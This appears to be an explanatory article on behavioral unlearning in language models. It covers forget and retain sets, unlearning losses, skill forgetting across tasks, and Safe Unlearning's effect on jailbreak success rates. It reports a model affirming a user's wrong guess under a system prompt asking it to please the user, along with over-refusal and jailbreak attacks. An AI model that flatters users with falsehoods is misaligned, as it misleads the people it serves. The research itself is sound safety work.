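# Whether unlearning a behavior in a language model carries over to new prompts and tasks

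## What does it mean for behavioral unlearning to generalize?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. The model usually still has some unwanted behaviors. For example, it may give instructions for a crime, flatter its user, or assert something it would deny in another conversation. Behavioral unlearning means changing the trained model so that it no longer shows one such behavior or skill, while its other behavior stays the same.

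To make a model unlearn a behavior, developers need two sets of examples. A *forget set* contains examples of the unwanted behavior. A *retain set* contains examples of wanted behavior, and developers train on it at the same time to preserve that behavior. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a forget set of 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and a retain set of 1,000 ordinary conversations. They included the conversations because a model trained only on the forget set may also start to reject harmless requests.

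Users can think up far more than a hundred requests, so a model that declined only the hundred used in the unlearning would be useless. The procedure is valuable almost entirely for its effect on *held-out prompts*, which are prompts that were not used in the unlearning. If the behavior disappears on those too, the unlearning has generalized.

Fine-tuning can also spread a bad tendency. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, though *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as uneven. Behavioral unlearning instead removes a behavior the model already has. Whether removing a behavior generalizes as far as inducing one is a separate empirical question, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measures both.

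### A behavior is not a fact

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with a user, such as affirming a mistaken answer even when the model can give the right one. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports an example in the open model QwQ-32B. When asked neutrally, the model correctly answers that Concorde was assembled in Filton. The researchers then added an instruction to please the user to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which precede the conversation) and had the user offer a wrong guess. The model restated the correct answer in its written reasoning but then affirmed the guess.

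Someone who wanted the model to forget the fact would have a fairly definite target: "Filton" must not come out, by whatever route the question arrives. Someone who wants to remove the behavior needs the fact to stay, because the model cannot correct the user without it. What has to go is the link between a kind of context and a kind of response. Tang and Khanna write this as an equation. Let $x$ be a question, $c^+$ a context that puts pressure on the model and $c^-$ a neutral one, with $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_\theta$ for the edited model. The aim is

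$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c^+) = \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c^-),$$

so that the edited model answers under pressure as the original did without it, and otherwise the two models should match. There is no string of words here to drive out. "Yes, that's right" is a perfectly good reply to a user who is right.

Their forget set therefore contains the model's own errors. They asked the model each question in both contexts and, for the sycophancy examples, kept only the cases where the neutral answer was correct and the pressured answer repeated the user's false claim. For QwQ-32B, they kept 36.5% of 7,268 candidates.

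Some behaviors are simpler because nobody wants them in any context, such as step-by-step help with a burglary. Unlearning can also target skills. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to make a model lose abilities, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, rather than particular facts. Hazardous expertise falls between knowledge and skill, since a model that can no longer help with a cyberattack has lost some of both.

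### Removing examples, or removing what they exemplify

Research on machine unlearning began with privacy. When a person withdraws consent, a company must remove their data from a model already trained on it. The company could train a new model without the data, but that takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for edits that need less compute and produce nearly the same model.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that this goal differs from the goal of removing a behavior, even though the literature uses one word for both. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the full training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\mathcal{S}$ the forget set. *Untraining* removes the influence of the particular examples in $\mathcal{S}$, and its reference model is

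$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}),$$

the model that would have resulted from training on everything except those examples. *Unlearning* removes the whole behavior that the examples represent. Its reference model is

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behavior, including all those that the developers never found. The unlearning procedure still receives only $\mathcal{S}$. It has to get from the part to the whole, and that is where generalization enters.

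In either case, the edit succeeds if the edited model is statistically hard to tell from the reference. For untraining, one standard version requires that, for any set of possible models, editing and retraining have probabilities of producing a model in that set that differ by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ plus a small remainder $\delta$. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues leave the exact measure of closeness open and call their definition a sketch.

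Untraining a forget set and removing the behavior it shows can require very different changes to a model. Suppose the training data contains ten thousand conversations in which somebody politely agrees with a false claim, and developers have collected fifty of them as the forget set. A model retrained without those fifty would still learn to agree from the rest. Leaving the original model unchanged is therefore nearly perfect untraining, but it does not remove the behavior. Triantafillou and colleagues relate this to memorization, which they measure as the probability that a model gives an example's label after training with that example, minus the same probability after training without it. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high because a model would not give that label without having seen the example. A typical example of a common behavior scores close to zero, so removing it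 barely changes the model. *Unmerge* (2026), a later paper on efficient unlearning, also concludes that when other examples of a concept remain in the data, untraining requires almost no edit, while removing the concept requires a large one. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every instance.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, had already found this problem in image classifiers. They corrupted part of the training data, for instance by adding a small patch of white pixels to some images and relabeling those images as a single class, so that the classifier learned to respond to the patch. They then gave various unlearning methods only a fraction of the corrupted images to remove. Retraining from scratch without that fraction is flawless untraining, but it failed to remove the damage even when the fraction was 80% and the corruption covered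 just 1% of the data. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the patch when given 10% of the corrupted images, but it significantly reduced overall accuracy. It failed completely on a second corruption, in which the researchers swapped labels between two classes. So a method can remove a corruption's effect when given only some of the corrupted data, but matching a model trained without $\mathcal{S}$ is the wrong goal.

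Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged by comparison with retraining, and to call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, and call that kind of deletion "untraining". The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both sides hold that a test built for one goal is weak evidence about the other. Authors have begun to sort existing benchmarks by goal. For example, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) treats WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, as an unlearning problem, and places TOFU, in which a model must forget invented authors, closer to untraining.

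Yoon and colleagues do identify a real weakness, though, because a request to "forget harmful behavior" depends on a policy. Somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step weapon instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and no dataset determines the answer. Triantafillou and colleagues concede a related limit, that their definition applies only where a well-defined subset of the training data gives rise to the behavior. General abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may come from examples of all kinds. They also note that researchers usually do not control the training data of large pretrained models, and that the forget set may not have been part of it. The model trained without $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ is therefore an ideal that researchers can seldom build for language models. In practice, they test held-out prompts and count how often the behavior still appears.

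### Why a few examples leave the target open

Whenever $\mathcal{S}$ is only part of $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$, it fits more than one behavior. For example, fifty conversations in which a model endorses a user's wrong guess about a trivia question could be examples of agreeing with wrong guesses about trivia, giving in whenever a user objects, believing whatever the prompt asserts, or saying anything the model does not hold true. Developers who want to unlearn different behaviors from this list may provide the same fifty conversations.

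This matters more because recent work on sycophancy suggests that the candidates can occur separately. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 versions of open models through the stages of their training and separated two behaviors. The first, deferring to a claim already in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"), was present in every base model tested, before any of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The second is dropping an answer already given when the user objects ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). Base models largely kept their answers, while every version with assistant training dropped them more often. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a matching division inside the network. A sparse set of early attention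 heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carries an opinion that the user states outright, and a distinct set acts when the user only expresses doubt. Unlearning with a forget set of stated opinions may therefore leave the mechanism for giving in to doubt unchanged. This is an inference from where the behaviors occur, since neither study ran an unlearning experiment on this question, but it is a reason to doubt that "sycophancy" is a single target.

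The opposite worry is that unlearning a behavior could also damage a useful one that relies on the same mechanism. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is one case of revising an answer in light of new information, which a good model should do when the information is good. They measured how often models changed an answer to match a suggestion. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the test questions, the suggested change would have corrected an error, so Opus 5 rejected many suggestions it should have accepted. In open models, they set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, and the models then also responded less to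 corrections from reliable sources.

The retain set narrows the choice. If it contains conversations in which the model rightly accepts a correction, then "never change an answer" no longer fits the data. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about facts: "The retain set thus defines the effective forget set". The same is true of behavior, perhaps even more so, because a behavior has no list of facts to define its limits.

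### What counts as new

An input can differ from the forget set in several ways, and success with one kind of difference does not imply success with another.

- **New prompts of the same task.** The user makes a different wrong guess about a different trivia question. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests that they had kept out of training. Their subject matter could be remote, bombs where the training had covered theft, but the task of responding to a harmful request was the same.
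- **New wording, format or language.** The content stays and its dress changes. The user may hint at the wrong guess, write in French, or ask for a multiple-choice letter. Jailbreaks, prompts that somebody has crafted to get around a model's safety training, mostly belong here.
- **New tasks.** The model reviews a user's manuscript, or repairs software for a user who has misdiagnosed the bug. *Cross-task generalization* is the effect that unlearning on one kind of task has on behavior in another. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tested it directly, by making a model forget one task and then examining it on others.

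The best-developed tests of generalization across wording and format come from studies of unlearning facts. Peleg and colleagues trained models to forget facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, using direct questions (how many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?) and reversed ones (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?). They tested the models on new paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank versions of both, and on indirect questions that refer to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming the shuttle. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions about it elicits it. The equivalent test for a behavior is a conversation that pressures the model to show the behavior without using any phrases from the forget set.

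These kinds are not sharply separated. For example, the results of Yao and colleagues suggest that an objection after the answer elicits a different behavior, even though it looks like a new format for the old trivia task. Whether a failure there counts against the unlearning depends on which behavior the developer meant to remove, and readers can't determine this afterwards if the study didn't specify it.

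Unlearning can also generalize too little or too much. *Under-forgetting* means that the unwanted behavior persists on inputs that the forget set did not cover. *Over-forgetting* means that wanted behavior disappears along with the unwanted. Peleg and colleagues call the problem asymmetric because unlearning must remove a limited target in all its forms while preserving everything else the model can do, which nobody can list.

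Over-forgetting can affect even the spelling of a word. In one comparison, models unlearned the Challenger disaster from a dataset in which the word "Challenger" occurred only among the facts to forget. With every method except the researchers' own, the models then gave wrong or garbled answers to a spelling question about the word. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that have both harmful and benign uses, is closer to behavioral unlearning. Gradient ascent, a simple suppression method, reduced answers to harmful questions to the lowest or joint lowest level on every model, but it also reduced performance on benign questions to below that of the base model. In chatbots, the most familiar form of over-forgetting is *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

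The same model can unlearn a behavior both too narrowly and too broadly. After training on fifty trivia conversations, it might still praise a bad manuscript because the author is proud of it, and also refuse to accept a correction from a user who is consulting an encyclopedia. Broader generalization is therefore desirable only when it reaches other instances of the unwanted behavior.

### What the training losses specify

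A training method works by minimizing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer asked for. Most methods add a term for the forget set to a weighted term for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

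Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. This usual retain term rewards the model for keeping good responses likely. The methods differ mainly in the forget term, which is always an average over the forget set and so includes no held-out prompts. Any effect on other prompts arises because the same weights produce all of the model's answers, and the loss does not directly control how far that effect extends.

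**Random-label fine-tuning** is the bluntest method. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas turned each skill into questions with two possible answers and trained the model on answers $\tilde{y}$ picked at random:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\right].$$

This kind of unlearning requires the model to guess on the training questions. The model can do this by losing the skill, or by keeping the skill and guessing only on those questions.

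**Gradient ascent** turns ordinary training around. It takes the unwanted response $y$ and makes it less likely, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a loss that pushes it down has no minimum. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the consequence on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero, and its answers turned to gibberish.

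**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is the remedy they proposed. It compares the current model with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the response becomes unlikely. NPO approaches gradient ascent as the constant $\beta$ goes to zero. In a simple mathematical model, the researchers proved that the edited weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

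Gradient ascent and NPO are both *suppression objectives*, meaning they specify which response must become unlikely but not what replaces it. In the sycophancy example, Tang and Khanna report that the probability moved to other replies the model already favored. These replies dropped the false statement but kept the ingratiating tone, so the result counts as removal if the target was the falsehood, but not if it was the ingratiation.

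**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** needs a pair of responses to each prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. With $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

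DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. How far the rejected one falls depends heavily on $\beta$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured the perplexity of harmful answers, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. On the training requests, perplexity was 1.80 for a Llama-3.1 model without any defense, 2.71 after DPO with a large $\beta$, and about 1.4 million after DPO with a small $\beta$. They count DPO as an unlearning method only when $\beta$ is small.

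**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the network's internal activity, and the words it produces do not enter the loss at all. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the hidden state, the list of numbers that some layer computes at a piece of text $t$, and $M_0(t)$ the same for the original model. The loss drives the hidden states for harmful text toward a random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$, and holds those for benign text in place:

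$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

The approach goes back to *The WMDP Benchmark*, in which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) said they wanted to remove "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". One version of their method replaced the random direction with the difference between the model's internal states for "You are a novice at" a dangerous subject and "You are an expert at" it. In both versions, the developer specifies what should happen inside the network but not what the model should answer.

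**Target-based fine-tuning** supplies the answer. The developer writes or generates a replacement $y^*$ and trains on it in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right].$$

The replacement may be a refusal, "I don't know", or, in the method Tang and Khanna call counterfactual distillation, the honest answer the same model gave without pressure. Training toward a replacement specifies the response to a forget-set prompt more fully than the other losses do, but it doesn't determine the rule the model uses to produce that response. A model can produce the right target because it reads the instruction to please the user without changing its answer, or because it has learned to ignore its system prompt, and both models can have the same loss on the forget set.

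## Does forgetting a skill on some examples remove it on new ones?

Fine-tuning a model on random labels may remove a skill, or it may only make the model guess on the training questions. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas ran the first systematic study of which happens, mainly using Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The result varied greatly from task to task.

### The experiment

The researchers used 21 standard multiple-choice tests (they name 19) on subjects such as science, commonsense, reading, mathematics, toxic language and grammar. They reduced every question to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50% on every test. The model's answer was the option to which it gave the higher average probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

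The researchers first trained the model on up to 1,000 questions with correct answers. They then trained it on the same questions with one of the two answer options chosen at random for each question on every pass through the data, and measured its accuracy on unseen questions. They used no retain set, so nothing in the training protected the model's other abilities.

They measured the outcome in two ways. With $A_{\text{tuned}}$ for accuracy after the correct answers and $A_{\text{forget}}$ for accuracy after the random ones, the *forget gap* and the *forget ratio* are

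$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{forget}} - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{forget}}}{A_{\text{tuned}} - \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 55%. The gap is 0.05 and the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so the model has lost most of the skill. If accuracy falls from 56% to 55%, the gap is again 0.05, but the ratio is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, so the model has kept most of the little skill it had.

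The researchers used a low learning rate (the size of each update) when training on random answers, because a high enough rate can destroy any skill. A skill that survived this training might not survive a higher rate. They also stopped training once accuracy on the test questions dropped below 50%, or after 100 passes, so a final score of 50% may come from a single dip. The high scores are more reliable, because those models still answered new questions correctly after all 100 passes.

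### Which skills disappeared

The models learned to answer the training questions almost at random, but the effect on new questions varied by task. Accuracy hardly changed on some tasks. On others it fell but stayed above its level before any fine-tuning, so the random answers had not fully undone what the model had just learned. On the rest it fell below that level, sometimes to chance. The table gives the accuracy on new questions that Zhang and colleagues found after training on random answers to either 1,000 or 100 questions.

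| Test | What it asks | 1,000 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another (pronouns) | 97% | 97% |
| ARC Easy | School science | 86% | 84% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 80% | 77% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 79% | 61% |
| CREAK | Whether a commonsense claim is true | 77% | 71% |
| ToxiGen | Whether a statement is toxic | 77% | 80% |
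| SciQ | Science | 76% | 84% |
| PIQA | Physical commonsense | 69% | 71% |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 66% | 63% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 63% | 73% |
| MathQA | Mathematics word problems | 56% | 52% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 50% | 66% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 50% | 77% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 50% | 59% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 50% | 71% |
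| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 50% | 57% |
| CB | Whether one sentence follows from another | 50% | 61% |
| COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | 50% | 51% |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 50% | 62% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models readily forget grammar and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), while commonsense is more resilient. This is roughly right, with many exceptions. The model ended at chance on RTE and CB, two entailment tests, yet it kept 79% on MultiNLI and 97% on WNLI, which also test entailment. It completely lost its skill on COPA, which requires commonsense. It also kept its skill on easy science but not on hard science. A developer could not have predicted the result with much confidence from the kind of skill a task involved.

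### The task tested matters more than the task trained on

The researchers also trained a model on each task's random answers and tested it on all the other tasks. The forget ratio depended mostly on the test task. Accuracy fell on some tasks almost regardless of what the model had trained on, and hardly fell on others. If the procedure had removed the skill it targeted, the forget ratio would have been highest when the training and test tasks were the same.

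For example, a model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but it guessed on entailment questions. On many tasks, accuracy fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same one. Accuracy on commonsense tasks held up well, but training on random answers to them generally damaged other skills more than training on random answers to other tasks did. With this method, choosing the forget set gives a developer little control over which skill the model loses.

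Ordinary fine-tuning on correct data has a similar effect. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo, a family of open models, on each of 85 tasks and measured how much worse each model then predicted some 140,000 documents from its original training data. They approximated the damage to document $j$ after training on task $i$ by a simple product:

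$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j.$$

Under this formula, the same documents are forgotten most whatever the new task is, and the task determines only the overall amount of forgetting. The formula explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo experiments. Similarity between the task and the document explained almost none of it, with every correlation below 0.1 in size. The columns in Zhang and colleagues' matrix may therefore reflect how easily fine-tuning in general damages each skill, and have little to do with unlearning. Jin and Ren also found that the pattern is less simple in more recent and capable models. A sum of three such products explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but about 65% in OLMo 2, so the column effect may be weaker in current models too.

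*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) seems to conclude the opposite, that unlearning mainly harms examples whose internal representations are close to those of the forget set. Its mathematical analysis of random labels covers logistic regression, which is far simpler than a transformer. The two results conflict only if questions on the same subject also have similar representations. A model may well represent two science questions very differently if they share little besides the subject.

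### Examples, labels and models

More training examples did not consistently increase forgetting. Zhang and colleagues describe the level of forgetting as similar with 100 and 1,000 questions, which holds for many tasks in the table, but accuracy differs by ten points or more on seven of the 19. On BoolQ, accuracy was 77% after training on 100 questions and at chance after training on 1,000. On MultiNLI, the larger set removed less of the skill. Both sets were used for 100 passes, so the larger one also involved ten times as many updates, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of more examples from that of more updates. Still, a shortage of examples cannot fully explain weak forgetting, because ARC Easy, WNLI and MRPC resisted forgetting with both set sizes.

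The researchers also trained on answers that were always wrong, to check whether the pattern was specific to random answers. A model that generalized this training to every new question would fall from 95% accuracy to 5%, so they replaced the chance level in the forget ratio with $1 - A_{\text{tuned}}$. The training carried over poorly to new questions on the same tasks as before. Even perfect generalization here would not be forgetting, since a model has to know the right answer to avoid it 95% of the time.

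The pattern was also broadly the same in GPT-J, a somewhat weaker model with 6 billion parameters, and in GPT-2, which has only 124 million, so it is unlikely to be specific to Llama 2. But all three are base models, so these results don't show whether the pattern holds in the trained assistants that people now use.

### Can anyone predict which skills will go?

Task difficulty, as measured by accuracy after fine-tuning, did not determine how much the model forgot. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge both consist of school science questions, and the model lost the ability to answer the harder set, ARC Challenge.

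Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model's confidence predicts how broadly it forgets. They measured confidence as the probability of the correct option relative to the wrong one before the random-answer training, and reasoned that overturning a strong preference should take a larger change in the weights. In the abstract, they call confidence a weak predictor, with lower confidence linked to broader forgetting. They call it partially predictive in the body of the paper but not predictive in the conclusion. Zhang's 2025 MIT thesis keeps the abstract's wording. With about twenty tasks, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.45 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a weak relationship would be hard to distinguish from none.

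They consistently endorse the last predictor, the variance of hidden states. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each question and summed the variance of its components across the task's questions. The lower this total, the more the model forgot on new questions. They interpret this to mean that broad tasks are harder to remove. This fits the idea that damage stays near the forget set, because when a task's questions have similar hidden states, a new question is bound to lie close to the training questions. A developer can compute the variance before unlearning anything and without knowing the correct answers. How well it predicts forgetting in other models is unknown.

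None of these measures predicted which individual questions within a task the model would forget. The questions the model learned first were slightly more likely to be the last it forgot.

### The answers survive inside the model

Even where the model guessed on new questions, it still had the information it needed to answer them. Zhang and colleagues showed this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They trained the probes on hidden states from the fifth-last layer to predict whether an answer to a question was correct, then tested them on new questions. The probes did about as well after the random-answer training as before it.

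The probe's success shows that the training left the information in place, so Zhang and colleagues call the forgetting shallow. It does not prove that the model itself could still use the information, because the probe learns from correct labels. Random labels can do more damage in other cases. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, compared eight methods for making an image classifier forget 20% of its training data. They then trained a new linear classifier on each model's internal features to recognize flowers. It reached 90% accuracy on a model retrained without the data and 75% after random labels, the lowest score of the eight methods.

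### Did the model lose the skill or the format?

In all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model chooses between two options. The random answers might have damaged its ability to make that choice while leaving the skill intact, which would explain why one task's random answers hurt performance on another and why the probes still worked.

This could happen if the model started to favor one answer word. Many of the language tests have the same two possible answers to every question, such as "yes" and "no", whereas the options in PIQA are sentences written for each question. A model that came to answer "yes" to every question would score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, however well it understood the sentences, but this change would not affect its PIQA score.

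Studies of factual knowledge show that a model can lose access to facts it still stores. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model to answer questions about invented people and then trained it on other people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Even at the end of the new training, brief retraining on half of the original questions was enough for the model to score about 96% on the other half. One person's birthday does not reveal another's, so the model must have kept the facts.

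Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, identified a mechanism for such a collapse. When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, training shifts the hidden states of the old facts in a common direction. This shift makes the model favor the new answers over the old ones, but the hidden states of the old facts remain distinct from one another. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse.

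Neither result applies directly to skills. Random answers pull the model toward both options, so they may not cause a shift like the one Palit and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test also works less well for skills, because training on half of a set of entailment questions can reteach a model entailment.

In the table, the model still scores 86% on ARC Easy, which rules out the simplest format explanation, that forgetting damaged its general ability to choose between two options. The explanation based on answer words also has exceptions. The model kept its skill on MRPC, ToxiGen and WNLI, which use a fixed pair of answers, but fell to chance on COPA, whose options are written for each question. Damage to the format may explain some of the losses, particularly those caused by another task's random answers, but it cannot explain why the model forgot some tasks and not others.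 Asking for the same judgments in free text would have better separated damage to the format from loss of the skill, but Zhang and colleagues scored only the two-way choice.

### Newer models and other methods

Later studies have tested other unlearning methods, but not on the full matrix of tasks. Several used a retain set in the same format as the forget set, which makes it easier to tell whether a model has lost the skill or the ability to answer in that format.

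In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models on arithmetic and then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One of their methods pushes the model's output probabilities toward equal values, which is close to what random answers do on average. Accuracy on new multiplication and division problems fell to 1.3%, while the model still solved 80% of new addition and subtraction problems. Both kinds of problem came as equations and as word problems, so losing the ability to handle one format cannot explain the difference. The skill returned quickly with further training on multiplication and division, which fits Zhang and colleagues' view that such forgetting is shallow.

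In an experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct, training on examples of the skills to be kept (the retain set) confined the loss to the unwanted skill. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, wanted the model to stop recognizing the names of people in a text but still recognize organizations, places and dates. They scored several methods by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed names and false alarms. One method trains a small add-on to the weights on the unwanted skill and then subtracts it. This reduced the score for people from 0.54 to 0.25, but the score for organizations also fell, from 0.45 to 0.16. Their own method, which alternates subtraction with training on the names to be kept, left a score of 0.14 for people and 0.52 for organizations.

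The same researchers tried to remove the ability to write Python programs and tested the result on new programming problems. The table shows the share of problems solved and accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Method | New programming problems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Direct preference optimization | 69.8% | 74.5% |
| Representation misdirection | 20.6% | 74.6% |
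| Subtracting an add-on | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Alternating method of Xie and colleagues | 0.3% | 65.1% |

For one skill in one model, different methods caused anything from no loss to almost complete loss, so the method matters as well as the task. Xie and colleagues suggest that direct preference optimization failed because the forget set was small. The strongest methods lowered mathematics scores by about nine points, and the alternating method did so even though its retain set consisted of mathematics problems from the same source.

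A system can also block a skill on new prompts without changing the model's weights. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) recorded the activity of a model's neurons on examples of a skill and marked the typical range of values. When a new query produced activity within that range, the system stopped the model and returned the message "Your query is not valid." On models from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B, this reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80% in most tests, and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. The model keeps the skill, but the system can recognize new problems that call for it because they produce activity similar to that of the original examples.

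Li and colleagues also removed one language at a time and tested the model on seven languages, which gives a small matrix like that of Zhang and colleagues. With the box, the largest losses were mostly in the language being removed. With their other method, which adjusts each neuron separately, removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused large losses in at least one language they meant to keep.

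## Does unlearning some harmful answers suppress others?

Training on random labels removed some skills on new questions and left others almost intact. Unlearning carries over better for harmful answers. With the best methods, a model that unlearns its answers to a hundred harmful requests also stops answering harmful requests on other subjects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this the *ripple effect*.

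The first version of the study, *Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested open models that are now old. The 2025 revision, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, used newer models and more kinds of attack.

### The experiment

In the revision, the researchers trained two open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on their 100 harmful requests and tested them on the 100 held-out ones. The test also used jailbreaks, or adversarial prompts, which were absent from training, so a method had to generalize to both new subjects and adversarial prompts to succeed. The researchers measured the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial prompts that still draw a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier.

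Refusal training, the standard approach, fine-tunes the model to refuse each harmful request and mixes in ordinary conversations. The researchers' own method, Safe Unlearning, adds a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}.$$

The last term is the NPO loss on the harmful answers, and $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are weights. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives refusal training, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the NPO term. The table shows how often hand-written adversarial prompts succeed on unseen requests, including for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

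| Model | No defense | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.5% | 40.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.5% | 22.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42.7% | 22.9% | 0.2% |

The gap was even larger for an automated attack on the Qwen models. The attack succeeded 53% to 65% of the time without a defense, 62% to 64% after refusal training and 1% to 5% after Safe Unlearning. Among the additional attacks, Safe Unlearning did worst against one on Mistral, which still succeeded 14% of the time, down from 76%.

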